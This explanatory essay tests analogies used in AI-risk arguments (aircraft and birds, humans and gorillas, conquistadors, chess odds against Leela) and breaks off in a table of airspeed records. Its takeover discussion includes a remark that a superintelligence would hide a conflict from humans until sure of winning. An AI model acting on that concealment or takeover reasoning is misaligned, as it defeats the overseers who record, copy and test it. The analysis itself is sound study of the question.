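# Superintelligent AI compared with fast machines, dominant powers and conquerors: what the analogies show about AI risk

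## Why is superintelligent AI compared with jets, empires and conquerors?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, including persuasion, planning and mathematics. No one has built such a system. The idea goes back at least to the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965), who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defined such a machine as one that could far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, until human intelligence was left far behind. He called this an "intelligence explosion", and later writers have relied heavily on the argument.

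In the debate about AI risk, a takeover is an outcome in which one or more AIs gain control that humans cannot take back. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, uses the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. A government or company that controlled a superintelligence might also have this advantage, and might choose not to use it. A takeover could also happen without such an advantage, if people gradually handed over control to many AI systems, none of them far ahead of the rest. Both terms rely on the idea of optimisation power, which is how strongly an agent can steer the world toward outcomes that it ranks highly and that would rarely occur by chance.

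### Arguing without precedents

Superintelligence has no past cases to count, and experts don't agree on a model of it. Insurers, by contrast, can price house fires by counting past fires, and engineers can judge a bridge before anyone builds it because they agree on the equations. Good listed the probabilities of events that have never occurred among the main difficulties of his subject, though he was thinking of how a machine would recall information, not whether it would be dangerous. He forecast that someone would more probably than not build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), who quoted that forecast in *Technological Singularity*, wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

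In a review of *By Parallel Reasoning*, a book on arguments by analogy, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran observes that these arguments are much weaker than deductive or statistical ones, so people typically use them in fields they don't yet understand well enough for anything better. Superintelligent AI is one such field. When Vinge asked himself what would happen a month or two after superhuman intelligence arrived, he answered that he had only analogies to point to, and gave the rise of humankind as one.

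In *Analogy*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025) defines an analogy as a similarity in which different things share the same system of relations, whether or not the things themselves are alike. A writer can therefore compare a Spanish captain with a computer program, even though the two have almost nothing in common as objects. The writer is claiming that each stands in the same relation to a larger and older society. The familiar side of the comparison is the source case, and the side it is meant to explain, here superintelligent AI, is the target case.

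### The four comparisons

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, gave a talk called *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* on a BBC radio discussion programme in about 1951. He ended by predicting that thinking machines would before long outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take charge at some stage. His only precedent was a novel, Samuel Butler's 1872 satire *Erewhon*. According to Time's *The Mind in the Machine*, the citizens in the novel abandon their mechanical inventions in a museum because they believe the machines would swallow up their souls. Writers since Turing have looked for real cases, and four kinds recur.

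Aircraft outfly birds without flapping. The idea is that a machine can far outperform a living thing at the same job while working on different principles, and that this may be as true of brains as it was of wings. Good made an early comparison of this kind, using electronic pulses instead of jets. He expected computers to become perhaps a million times faster than the brain. But he recognized that the comparison was weakened by the brain's ability to do far more things at once than any computer of his day. He therefore thought it fairly probable that an ultraintelligent machine would also need to work in parallel on a huge scale.

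The second comparison is between humans and other animals. Vinge pointed out that animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, whereas people can try out actions in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that machines that ran such trials even faster would leave us as far behind as we have left the animals. He added that the kind of machine Good described would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk, made a related point in a 2008 chapter, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk". He wrote that the village idiot and Einstein, whom people tend to treat as the two ends of the scale of intelligence, would nearly coincide on a scale that included every possible mind. The version of the comparison that most people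 now meet first is in Bostrom's book, where he argues that the fate of gorillas depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that ours might come to depend on a superintelligence in the same way.

The comparison with technologically dominant powers owes much of its fame to a remark the physicist Stephen Hawking made about aliens. In a 2010 documentary, he said that if extraterrestrials visited us, the outcome would be much like that of Columbus's landing in America, "which didn't turn out well for the Native Americans" (Heussner 2010, *Stephen Hawking*, ABC News). He returned to the Columbus comparison in a 2016 documentary (National Geographic 2018). Hawking also feared superintelligent AI, but he did not make this remark about it. Aliens and superintelligent AI would both be minds from outside our species with abilities beyond ours. There is at least one large difference, which is that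 Columbus brought his ships and weapons with him, while an AI would have to start with whatever humans had built and connected it to.

*Superintelligence FAQ*, a 2016 layman's introduction loosely adapted from Bostrom's book, addresses many newcomers' doubt that a single program in a supercomputer, however clever, would stand a chance against the world. The conquistadors seem to offer an answer. Hernán Cortés in Mexico and Francisco Pizarro in Peru each set out with a few hundred Spaniards, far from any support from home, against an empire of millions, and both empires fell. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo based a 2020 essay on these conquests.

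### A test for analogies

Paul Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) describes the basic form of an argument from analogy. We observe that a source resembles a target in certain known respects and has some further feature, and we infer that the target has that feature too, or one like it. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued this way for life on other planets. Like the Earth, the other planets orbit the sun and turn on their axes, and several have moons. Since the Earth has inhabitants, Reid thought it "not unreasonable" to think that the other planets might too.

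An argument from analogy can't be graded by counting the resemblances and subtracting the differences, because even a perfect resemblance may have no bearing on the conclusion. For example, "has the same colour as", said of swans, behaves logically just like "is congruent with", said of line segments. Every swan has the same colour as itself; if one swan matches a second, the second matches the first; and if the second also matches a third, so does the first. The same is true of congruent line segments. Swans of one colour commonly gather in groups, but no one would conclude from this that congruent line segments do too.

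In a 1966 book, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse distinguished two kinds of relation in an analogy. Horizontal relations hold between the source and the target (the Earth has a moon, and Mars has moons). Vertical relations hold within each of them, such as any connection between having a moon and supporting life. Counting similarities leaves out the vertical relations. Hesse set three conditions for a good analogical argument in science. The two cases must share observable properties. In the source, those properties must be causally connected to the feature that the argument infers in the target. And the target must not be known to lack any essential property or causal relation of the source.

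Bartha broadly accepts these conditions but finds each too strict. Analogies in mathematics involve no observable properties. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve features that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, and in 1749 he predicted that pointed metal would attract lightning as it attracted the fluid. His argument was reasonable even though he knew of no causal link between the twelve features and the thirteenth. Bartha adds that whether a difference is essential depends on what the argument is meant to establish. His own account keeps two requirements. In the source, the known similarities must be clearly connected to the feature in question. There must also be reason to think that a connection of the same kind could hold in the target, which means that there is no critical disanalogy. A disanalogy is a difference between the two cases that weakens the inference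 from one to the other.

Hesse and Bartha both start from accepted statements about the source. With conquests five centuries old, about which the victors wrote many of the accounts, it is safer to check those statements too. That gives four questions to put to any of the comparisons:

1. Are the facts of the source case right?
2. Which cause produced the result there?
3. Is that cause present in the target case?
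4. Which differences would break the inference?

A legal case about a bottle of ginger beer shows how analogies work. In 1932 the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, ruled on the claim of a customer who had fallen ill because of a dead snail in the bottle. The court held that the manufacturer had owed her reasonable care, because the product could foreseeably do harm and she had no chance to examine it before she drank. The ground of a ruling plays the role in law that a cause plays in science, so whether the principle applies to another case depends on whether that case shares the ground. A lift passenger is in the same position as the customer, and in 1941 a court extended the principle to an engineering firm whose negligent repair had brought a lift down. The principle did not cover a workman who used a defective crane, because he had been able to examine it and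 even knew of its defects. A crane looks far more like a lift than a lift looks like a bottle of ginger beer, but that resemblance mattered less than the workman's chance to examine the crane, which removed the reason for the original ruling.

The four answers can't be combined into a score. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has formulated an acceptable general rule for inference by analogy. Deciding what is relevant requires knowledge of the particular case, which makes the third question the hard one for AI. A court could find out what the workman knew about his crane, but nobody can examine a superintelligence to find out whether it would have the advantages of a Cortés, because none exists.

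### Explaining, proving possible, estimating

How much scrutiny an analogy must withstand depends on its purpose, and an analogy used only to explain has to withstand the least. *Analogical Reasoning* (Gentner and Smith, 2012) gives the example of comparing an electric circuit to a plumbing system, which helps a beginner picture something invisible. This comparison is very well supported, because equations of the same form describe both systems. The voltage difference along a wire equals the current times a constant resistance, Δv = iR, and the pressure difference along an idealised pipe equals the flow rate times a constant. No such equation links the relationship between gorillas and humans to the one between humans and machines. A writer can use the gorilla comparison to explain what a wide gap in ability would mean without such an equation, but that explanation gives no reason to expect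 the gap.

An analogy can also prove that something is possible, because one well-established case refutes the claim that it never happens. Lions are a fair reply to a sceptic who holds that cleverness alone cannot overcome size and strength. People keep lions in zoos, and *Superintelligence FAQ* describes intelligence as the only advantage people have over them. This example establishes that a physically weaker species can dominate a stronger one, but it takes a separate argument to show that a computer program could dominate the people who run it. An analogy that doesn't prove anything may still show that an idea deserves a closer look. Charles Darwin claimed no more than this for the likeness between selection by breeders and selection in nature. He wrote that it made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree", and he then set out to see how many facts the hypothesis would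 explain.

An analogy needs the most support when it is used to estimate how likely something is. A case chosen because it ended in conquest cannot show how often such ventures succeed. That estimate also requires the expeditions that failed and the technological leads that did not result in conquest. It depends, too, on how closely the new case resembles the successful ones, and capable people can disagree about this even when they consider the same similarities. For example, the philosopher Susan Stebbing thought Reid's argument about the planets "not unplausible" because it claimed so little, while John Stuart Mill appears to have rejected it because too little was known about the planets.

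Writers easily shift between these uses, as Hawking did in two remarks about Columbus. In 2010 he predicted that the outcome of an alien visit "would be" much the same as when Columbus landed. By 2016 he was saying that a meeting with an advanced civilisation "could be" like that one, a claim that a single historical case can support much better. Ian O'Neill, a space producer at Discovery News, told Heussner in 2010 that the prediction was one-sided, since there was an equal chance of meeting a friendly race. The complaint is fair, but there is no more evidence for an equal chance than for Hawking's prediction, and not knowing which outcome will happen does not make the two equally likely.

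## What is optimisation power, and how far can it make up for a lack of resources?

Anyone who expects a superintelligence to overcome humanity's head start in people, factories and weapons expects ability to stand in for resources. Testing this idea requires some measure of ability. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed one that applies to anything with preferences, whether a person or a chess program. First rank the possible outcomes by the agent's preferences. Then find the fraction of outcomes that are at least as good as the one the agent achieved, and take minus the base-2 logarithm of that fraction:

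optimisation power in bits = −log₂(fraction of outcomes at least as good)

An outcome in the best half scores 1 bit, one in the best quarter scores 2, and each further bit halves the fraction. A result in the best 1 in 1,000 scores about 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Yudkowsky chose logarithms because the fractions become extremely small. For example, randomly reshuffling a book's letters would take far more than a trillion tries to produce a play as good as one of Shakespeare's. Where some outcomes are likelier than others, the fraction is replaced by a baseline, which is the probability of a result at least as good if nobody were steering.

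A six-digit lock has a million possible codes, and only one opens it, so finding that code takes about 20 bits of optimisation power. The figure is the same whether a safecracker finds the code by feeling for a slight looseness in each wheel, a thief tries every code, which takes at most about eleven and a half days at one code per second, or someone bribes the owner.

The score depends on whose preferences rank the outcomes. The lock's owner wants it to stay shut, and 999,999 of the million settings keep it shut, so a shut lock scores almost nothing by her preferences. A ranking also leaves out how much better one outcome is than another, so opening an empty locker scores the same as opening a bank vault if their locks have the same number of digits. And an observer who doesn't know the preferences can invent them afterwards. Any sequence of 30 coin tosses scores 30 bits if somebody wanted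 exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky's answer was that the supposed preferences must save more bits in predicting later events than it takes to state them.

The baseline matters just as much. If the owner is known to use a date as her code, only about 36,500 settings are worth trying, and opening the same lock counts as 15 bits instead of 20. People also choose baselines without noticing. Yudkowsky pointed out that people give little credit for a solution that seems obvious to a human, although a chimpanzee might never find it. He thought this was one reason people kept saying that AI had made no progress.

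The measure's most serious weakness for comparing clever agents with well-supplied ones is that it doesn't separate skill from resources. The economist Robin Hanson raised this in a comment under the essay, writing that it was not yet clear what distinguished optimisation power from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky agreed that intelligence was more than a number of bits. He defined it as "efficient cross-domain optimization" and suggested dividing the optimisation power by the resources used. That would rank the safecracker above the thief who spent eleven days at the dials, but it would first require a common unit for resources as different as days of work and bribes.

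A reader of *Seq Rerun Measuring Optimization Power*, a 2012 reposting of Yudkowsky's essay, suggested counting bits per second but immediately saw that the score would rise with the speed of the processor, even though running a desk calculator a billion times faster would not make it intelligent. In *How to measure optimisation power*, a discussion from the same year, another reader replied that the measure already implicitly included costs such as memory and processor cycles. This is true only if the agent's own ranking of outcomes takes those costs into account, which the ranking of a thief who cares only about getting the lock open does not. In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, mattmacdermott (2023) was still comparing several proposals, in the hope that one would do for optimisation what Claude Shannon's theory had done for information. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody could calculate the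 exact figure for the vast majority of real problems.

### One quantity or many?

Bostrom uses the same phrase for something different. In *Superintelligence*, optimisation power is the effort, weighted by its quality, that goes into making a system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. He relates them like this:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

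Yudkowsky's number describes a result, while Bostrom's describes the effort put into improving a system, which can come from human engineers or, once it is capable enough, from the system itself. Suppose that the system does all the work and that its effort is proportional to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance stays constant, I grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, I grows at a constant rate. If recalcitrance is inversely proportional to I, the growth rate is proportional to I², and on paper I becomes infinite after a finite time. Good's intelligence explosion is therefore one of several possibilities, and which of them would happen depends on recalcitrance, which no one has measured. Bostrom acknowledged that the equation is only qualitative until someone specifies how to quantify its terms.

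The equation also treats intelligence as a single number. Hanson criticised this assumption in his June 2011 essay "The Betterness Explosion". He imagined somebody who discovers a grand theory of betterness and uses it to become healthier, richer, better organised and better at improving the theory, until he rules the world. Nobody worries about this happening, because "better" covers thousands of unrelated improvements and we have no reason to think one theory explains them all. Hanson suspected that "intelligence" might likewise cover many separate mental abilities. He didn't rule out a powerful general theory of intelligence, but he wanted clearer signs of one before he took the fear of an intelligence explosion seriously.

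One response is to define intelligence by what it achieves. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) cite a finding by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter that definitions from across the cognitive sciences converge on an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they call this the "optimization power" concept of intelligence. This gives a single quantity, but like an average school mark, it can rise because of an improvement in one area. Hanson questioned whether different abilities would rise together. People who do well on one mental test usually do well on others, but chess programs are a clear exception to this pattern, since they play far better than any human and can do nothing else.

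### Playing without a queen

That narrowness makes chess useful here, because a single number can measure a player's skill, and the player's resources are visible on the board. Strong players have long given weaker ones "odds" by removing some of their own pieces before the game. By convention a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, so each side normally starts with 39 points, not counting the king.

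Skill has a scale too, devised by the physicist Arpad Elo. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the formula gives the stronger player's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a point:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Equal players can each expect a score of 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76, a lead of 400 gives 0.91 and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. The formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate the rating at which a player performed from their score and their opponents' average rating. The International Chess Federation (FIDE) requires a rating of 2,500 for the grandmaster title, and the best human player is rated a little above 2,800. The best programs, or engines, are rated about 3,600. Ratings can only be compared within one pool of players, and those on the website Lichess are well above FIDE's.

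In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal tested how large a material advantage an ordinary player needs against the chess engine Stockfish 14. titotal was rated about 1,100, which gave a nominal chance of roughly 1 in 1.3 million of winning a normal game. titotal lost only one game in ten when Stockfish played without its queen, and about half when it played without two bishops. When Stockfish played without a rook, titotal lost nearly every game and needed some 50 games to get a single win. If titotal's chance in a normal game is the baseline, each of these wins is worth about 20 bits on Yudkowsky's measure, the same as opening the lock. titotal's skill had not changed, so the extra bits came entirely from the missing pieces.

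Grandmasters used to do well with much less help. In 2020 David Smerdon convincingly won a match at knight odds against the engine Komodo. Smerdon writes in *Knight Slays Dragon* that the game he lost was the first official win by an engine over a grandmaster in a rapid game at knight odds.

That changed with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, a Vietnamese press report, says that Leela started with only the rules and had played more than 2.5 billion games against itself by June 2024. Most of the results at odds come from the project itself. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) covers two knight-odds matches from 2024, and its *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) covers a rook-odds event with cash prizes. Its *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) covers a public contest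 in which Leela gave up its queen in return for a knight. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs the bots on his home computers, posted other scores in three threads on a computer chess forum, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025), *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025) and *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025). The organisers are reporting on their own engine, but VnExpress gives the same results for the first three matches below.

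In the table, a clock of 3+2 means that a player has three minutes for the whole game plus two seconds for each move.

| Leela plays without | Opponent | Clock | Leela's wins, draws, losses | Leela's score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight, March 2024 | David Navara | 3+2 and other fast games | 2, 2, 6 | 30% | Leela Chess Zero |
| Knight, December 2024 | Awonder Liang | 3+2 and other fast games | 6, 7, 1 | 68% | Leela Chess Zero |
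| Knight, January 2025 | Joel Benjamin (rated 2,473) | 60+30 | 1, 5, 2 | 44% | Kaufman |
| Knight, January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana (world number 2) | 3+2 | 8, 1, 0 | 94% | Kaufman |
| Knight, May 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | 3+2 | 13, 2, 1 | 88% | Kaufman |
| Rook, mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | 3+2 | 7, 5, 2 | 68% | Kaufman |
| Rook, February to December 2025 | Top-50 grandmasters (average 2,714) | mostly 3+2 | 39, 11, 9 | 75% | Leela Chess Zero |
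| Rook, November 2025 | Club players and masters (average 2,166) | 90+30 | 18, 8, 5 | 71% | Leela Chess Zero |
| Queen, November 2024 to January 2025 | Players above 3,000 on Lichess | 1+0 | 338, 50, 58 | 81% | Kaufman |
| Queen, in return for a knight, 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | 3+1 | 14 points to 20 | 41% | Leela Chess Zero |

The first two rows are the most instructive pair because Navara and Liang had almost identical ratings (Liang's was 2,687, according to the forum thread *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*), and Leela started without a knight against both. Navara won easily. Sadler, a grandmaster who writes about engines, lists the rules Navara set himself: keep the king safe, exchange queens when possible, keep the position simple and quiet, avoid weaknesses and watch the clock. Nine months later, Liang won only one of his fourteen games. By Elo's formula, the two scores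 are roughly 280 points apart. Two dozen games are too few to fix that figure precisely, but Leela clearly did better against Liang, and later grandmasters fared no better than he did in fast games.

Between the two matches, the project switched to a neural network trained specially for odds. An ordinary engine chooses the move that is best against perfect replies, which is a poor guide when it is a queen down, because every move then loses against perfect replies. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains the alternative with rock-paper-scissors. A player who picks at random can't be exploited, but a player who exploits an opponent's habits can do better. The odds bots choose moves that humans are likely to answer badly. They also avoid exchanging pieces because, as Kaufman points out, being behind by 9 to 8 is better than being behind by 5 to 4. One amateur, in *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*,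 compared the experience to "playing chess while tired".

Extra time helps the human more than the engine. At rook odds, Leela's results in fast games against top grandmasters correspond to a rating of 2,909. In Jerusalem, where the humans had an hour and a half each, the same bot performed at 2,321 while still moving at its usual fast pace. Leela Chess Zero's estimate of the normal difference in quality between fast and slow chess is about 500 points, so time mattered somewhat more than usual at these odds. In the queen-for-knight contest, Leela won over 86% of the points in the first 300 games, played mostly at 3+0 (three minutes each, with no time added per move). The organisers then added one second per move, and Leela's performance fell by more than 100 points. Beating it took more than 70 moves on average, so the added time came to over a minute per game. Even then, Xiong was the only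 player to finish ahead. The one-minute games at queen odds are the weakest evidence about thinking because, as Blass notes in the Benjamin thread, such games also reward whoever moves the mouse fastest.

The value of a piece also depends on who receives it. Kaufman, quoted by titotal, estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master (the title below grandmaster), about 600 to a player rated 1,800 and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece anyway. The recent games fit the upper end of this range. By Leela Chess Zero's estimate from the Jerusalem results, a player rated about 2,600 would break even against the engine in slow chess with an extra knight, and one rated about 2,400 with an extra rook. These ratings are roughly 1,000 and 1,200 points below the engine's. Even this much material is worth little without the skill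 to use it. Nobody in Jerusalem won at rook odds with an accuracy below 97%, as measured with Stockfish, and some players lost with 92%.

In some positions, greater skill gives little advantage. Benjamin won his first two games by locking the pawns together in the centre, which creates a kind of position that engines have long handled badly. He won no more games once he stopped getting such positions. An amateur with a Lichess rating of 2,082 reported in Kaufman's thread that he had drawn five of his fourteen games at rook odds and lost the other nine. In several of the draws, he blocked the whole board with pawns and then moved his king back and forth between two squares until the game was drawn.

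titotal ran the Stockfish experiment in reply to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had argued that there was no point in asking how a fight with a superior AI would go, just as an amateur facing a grandmaster can expect to lose without knowing which moves will do it. titotal's answer was that an amateur can beat the best engine in the world if he has an extra queen, and that there will always be some shortage of resources that no intelligence can overcome. The general point is sound. A king alone can't checkmate anybody. But an experiment with one engine finds only the handicap that defeats that engine. A queen was plenty for an 1,100-rated player against Stockfish, whereas Leela Chess Zero now thinks that a human needs nearly the strength of an international master to break even in fast games against the bot designed to play without one. Anyone who had used the Stockfish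 result to decide how large an advantage was safe would have set the limit too low.

### More room for skill, or less

titotal points out that, unlike chess, a conflict with an AI would involve secrets, far more possible strategies, new technology, defections and betrayals. titotal thinks all of these favour the more intelligent side. Cortés's small force, for example, grew because he found local allies. Clancy, in a comment on an online forum, suggested that chess may leave too little room for radically new ideas, and that Go would be a useful second case because its space of strategies is much larger. If AlphaGo Zero had found more in Go that humans had missed, this would suggest that superintelligence becomes more powerful as problems become more open. A reader of titotal's post noted that in computer strategy games, the computer often receives large amounts of extra resources at the higher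 difficulty levels, yet good human players still reliably beat it.

The combination lock shows why open rules matter. If the owner picked her code at random and the mechanism gives no clues, a genius needs as many attempts as a fool, half a million on average, because reasoning can't deduce a random number. But a thief can also cut through the shackle or befriend the owner, whereas a chess player has to stay within the rules of the game.

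Open rules also help the side with more resources. The largest usual handicap in chess is a queen, worth 9 of a side's 39 points. An AI that humans discovered early might face the world's combined armed forces while it still depended on humans for electricity and computers, and titotal remarks that it is hard to outthink a missile on its way to the server farm. One reader replied that no superintelligence would let humans find out about the fight before it was sure of winning. The contest would then be about concealment, and missiles would matter less. Humans would still have an advantage, however, because the people who run an AI can record what it does, copy it and test the copies, none of which a chess player can do to an opponent.

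Chance also limits what skill can achieve. Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay ranked games by how much intelligence can affect the result, from fair roulette, where it has no effect, through blackjack, where it has a little, to chess and Go. A gambler whose number comes up on a wheel with 37 pockets has achieved an outcome of about 5 bits, but over a thousand spins he will do no better than anyone else. Wars and elections fall between roulette and chess. The more capable side wins more often, which is a great advantage over many rounds but a smaller one for an agent that gets a single attempt and must not fail.

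Chaos limits prediction even where nothing is random. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in measuring the present grow exponentially, so the forecast eventually becomes useless. If the error doubles every two days, measuring the starting conditions ten times more accurately makes the forecast last about a week longer, and a thousand times more accurately adds about twenty days. Better instruments and cleverer models therefore bring diminishing returns. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the real atmosphere is even harder to predict, because errors in small eddies double much faster than errors in large ones. He estimated that even nearly perfect measurements could not extend a detailed forecast beyond two or three weeks.

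But an agent can often control what it can't forecast. People can build a roof without knowing what next month's weather will be. Anyone can predict that Leela will beat a beginner without being able to predict its moves, because Leela responds to whatever the beginner does. Yudkowsky thinks it makes sense to describe something as an optimiser when its final result is easier to predict than the steps on the way. Chaos would therefore do much more damage to a plan that needed a long chain of exact predictions about how people would react than to one that left room for correction. But each correction takes an observation and an action, so an agent with few sensors, machines or helpers can make fewer of them.

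## What do jets and other fast machines show about AI?

Unlike Leela, which overtook the best human players in a game with fixed rules, aircraft became faster than birds in the physical world. People have drawn three conclusions about AI from this: that human intelligence is not the highest possible, that progress in AI may suddenly speed up or stall as aircraft speeds did, and that engineers will make AI safe as they made jets safe.

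### Faster than any bird

AISafety.info, a website that publishes introductions to AI safety, points out that people have built skyscrapers much larger than themselves, bulldozers much stronger and aeroplanes much faster. It says there are similarly good reasons to think that machines can eventually become much better than people at solving problems in general.

The facts about flight are correct. According to *Aircraft Speed Records*, the fastest bird in level flight is the red-breasted merganser, at 80 mph, and a peregrine falcon has reached 217 mph in a dive. The official airspeed record passed the merganser's speed in June 1911 and the falcon's in October 1922. In 1976 the SR-71, an American spy plane, flew at 2,193 mph, about 27 times as fast as the merganser.

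It is also fairly clear why aircraft outperform birds. Evolution keeps whatever works at each step and can't plan ahead. An aircraft doesn't have to hatch from an egg, feed itself or heal, so it can carry an engine that no bird could grow. AISafety.info applies the same reasoning to brains. It argues that humans are merely the first generally intelligent design that worked, and that the birth canal limits the size of a baby's head, while a computer can fill a warehouse.

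The programmer Maciej Cegłowski uses a cheetah instead of a bird in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk on his website Idle Words that attacks Bostrom's book of the same name. He remarks that someone who met a cheetah in pre-industrial times might have thought that nothing could go faster. A motorcycle can, but evolution had to produce people before there could be one. There may likewise be minds far cleverer than ours that evolution could not produce directly but that people, or machines built by people, could build.

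This is a good argument that human intelligence need not be near the limit just because we know of nothing higher. It doesn't show where the limit is or when machines might exceed human intelligence. Cegłowski says that the cleverest possible mind might be twice as smart as a person or sixty thousand times as smart, and that nobody knows how to find out. Similarly, someone who measured a falcon's dive in 1800 could not have predicted from it whether a machine would go faster in 1922 or in 2922.

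Speed is also much easier to compare than intelligence. A jet beats a duck in miles per hour, but it can't land on a pond or raise ducklings. Cegłowski doubts that intelligence is a quantity anyone can maximise. He suggests that the human level might be a trade-off, and that despair would cripple a much cleverer mind. AISafety.info considers a similar doubt, that success depends more on courage or determination than on intelligence, and replies that developers could improve those traits too. One reader objected that more courage means less caution, and another answered that a machine could probably still have more of both than people do. That seems right as far as it goes, since nobody has shown that people already have the best possible balance of courage and caution.

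The cheetah comparison supports only one of the six premises that Cegłowski finds in Bostrom's case. The others are that thinking minds exist, that brains obey ordinary physics, that computers can still become much smaller and faster, that an artificial mind would work at electronic speed, and that it would want to keep improving itself. He mocks the last premise most, saying that his cleverest roommate did nothing but smoke and play World of Warcraft, and that no surgeon has become the world's best by repeatedly operating on the part of his brain that is good at surgery.

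He also doubts that a great advantage in intelligence would bring control. Stephen Hawking could not have persuaded a cat to get into a carrier, and in the 1930s Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to get rid of the emus that were troubling farmers. The cat is a weak example because people understand language, which makes them much easier to persuade than cats. He gives a better example: Intel's best chip designers, stranded on a desert island, would need centuries to make a microchip, because much of what we call intelligence is spread across a whole civilisation. An AI with access to human writing and factories would not be stranded, but it would depend on the people who ran the factories.

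Much of the rest of the talk is about the believers, whom Cegłowski compares to a religious movement. That comparison might be a reason to examine their argument more carefully, but it doesn't show that any of the premises are false.

A jet also has no goals and isn't competing with the duck for anything, so its speed alone isn't evidence of what happens when a more capable agent wants what a weaker one has. Flying fast is different from thinking fast, which would have its own effects.

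### Did the builders have to understand birds?

How soon machines could pass us depends partly on whether their builders must first work out how brains work. Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, argues that they probably don't have to. He imagines a debate between Shorty, who expects powerful AI soon, and Longs, who lists the many things that brains have and artificial neural networks lack. He then sets the same debate in the late 1800s, about flying machines. Longs objects that birds flap their wings, replace their feathers and soar long distances in a way nobody can explain. Before the Wright brothers flew, people who watched buzzards glide had guessed that the birds drew some mysterious lift from the air, and few had realised that air moves up and down as well as sideways. Longs is right about the birds, but people built aeroplanes anyway.

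Kokotajlo thought that the main obstacle to flight had been the engine. He guessed that flight became possible at about the time when engines matched bird muscle in power for their weight. He looked up the Wright Flyer's motor and found that it was close to this level. A research assistant then collected figures for other engines, which showed that power for weight had been rising and reached the level of bird muscle at around the time of the first flights. Kokotajlo's Shorty expects the size of a network and the length of its training to play the part of engine power in AI. Shorty proposes as a milestone a network as large as a human brain, trained for as long as a human lifetime.

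A better engine makes the rest of a flying machine easier to design. Kokotajlo grants that Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have failed even with an engine a hundred times as powerful. But an engine that strong would have let people fly with very crude designs, so they would have needed less insight to find a design that worked.

He also explains why the brain's complexity should not impress us much. A brain ten times the size would use ten times the energy, and a childhood ten times as long would give predators many more chances. Evolution therefore had good reason to find intricate economies, even if a larger and simpler brain would have been just as clever. We would see a complicated, efficient brain in either case:

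P(complicated brain | a simple design would also work) ≈ P(complicated brain | no simple design would work)

If two explanations predict an observation about equally well, the observation gives almost no reason to prefer either. Kokotajlo concludes that a sceptic who names something brains have and machines lack must also show that powerful AI needs it and that developers won't get it soon. Aeroplanes, for example, work fine even though they use energy much less efficiently than birds do.

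Kokotajlo tests this on the best candidate he can find, people's ability to learn from much less data than machines do. An AI can practise driving or call-centre work for as long as it needs, but one that learned slowly while running a company or an army would make serious mistakes, and the world might change before it had learned enough. Kokotajlo considers this a good argument, though it has not yet persuaded him. He suspects that in 1895 someone could have made an equally plausible argument about how hard it would be to control an aircraft.

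*Brains, Planes, Blimps, and Algorithms* gives the Wright brothers' study of birds more credit. They spent a lot of time watching birds, helped develop simple models of lift, tested them in wind tunnels and built gliders based on what they found. Kokotajlo replies that insight decided who would fly first, while engines decided in which decade. His graph can't establish this, because engines and knowledge of aerodynamics improved over the same years, so flight might have had to wait for both. Some of the data is also rough, since many of the steam engine figures include the weight of the whole locomotive. Both accounts agree that the Wrights needed to understand lift but not feathers. Nobody knows which features of the brain AI researchers would need to understand in the same way.

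Kokotajlo calls the precedent weak evidence. He offers no argument in the essay that size and training time are the variables that matter for AI. He would also like to see a study of whether flight was typical of inventions that had a model in nature.

### From the Wright Flyer to the SR-71

Airspeed records show how quickly a machine can improve once it works at all. These are some of the records from 1903 to 1976.

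| Date | Aircraft | Engine | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1903 | Wright Flyer | Piston | 7 mph (11 km/h) over the ground, into a wind; about 31 mph (50 km/h) through the air |
| November 1906 | Santos-Dumont 14-bis | Piston | 26 mph (41 km/h), the first official record |
| June 1911 | Nieuport IIN | Piston | 81 mph (130 km/h) |
| October 1922 | Curtiss R | Piston | 223 mph (359 km/h) |
| October 1934 | Macchi M.C.72 | Piston | 441 mph (709 km/h) |
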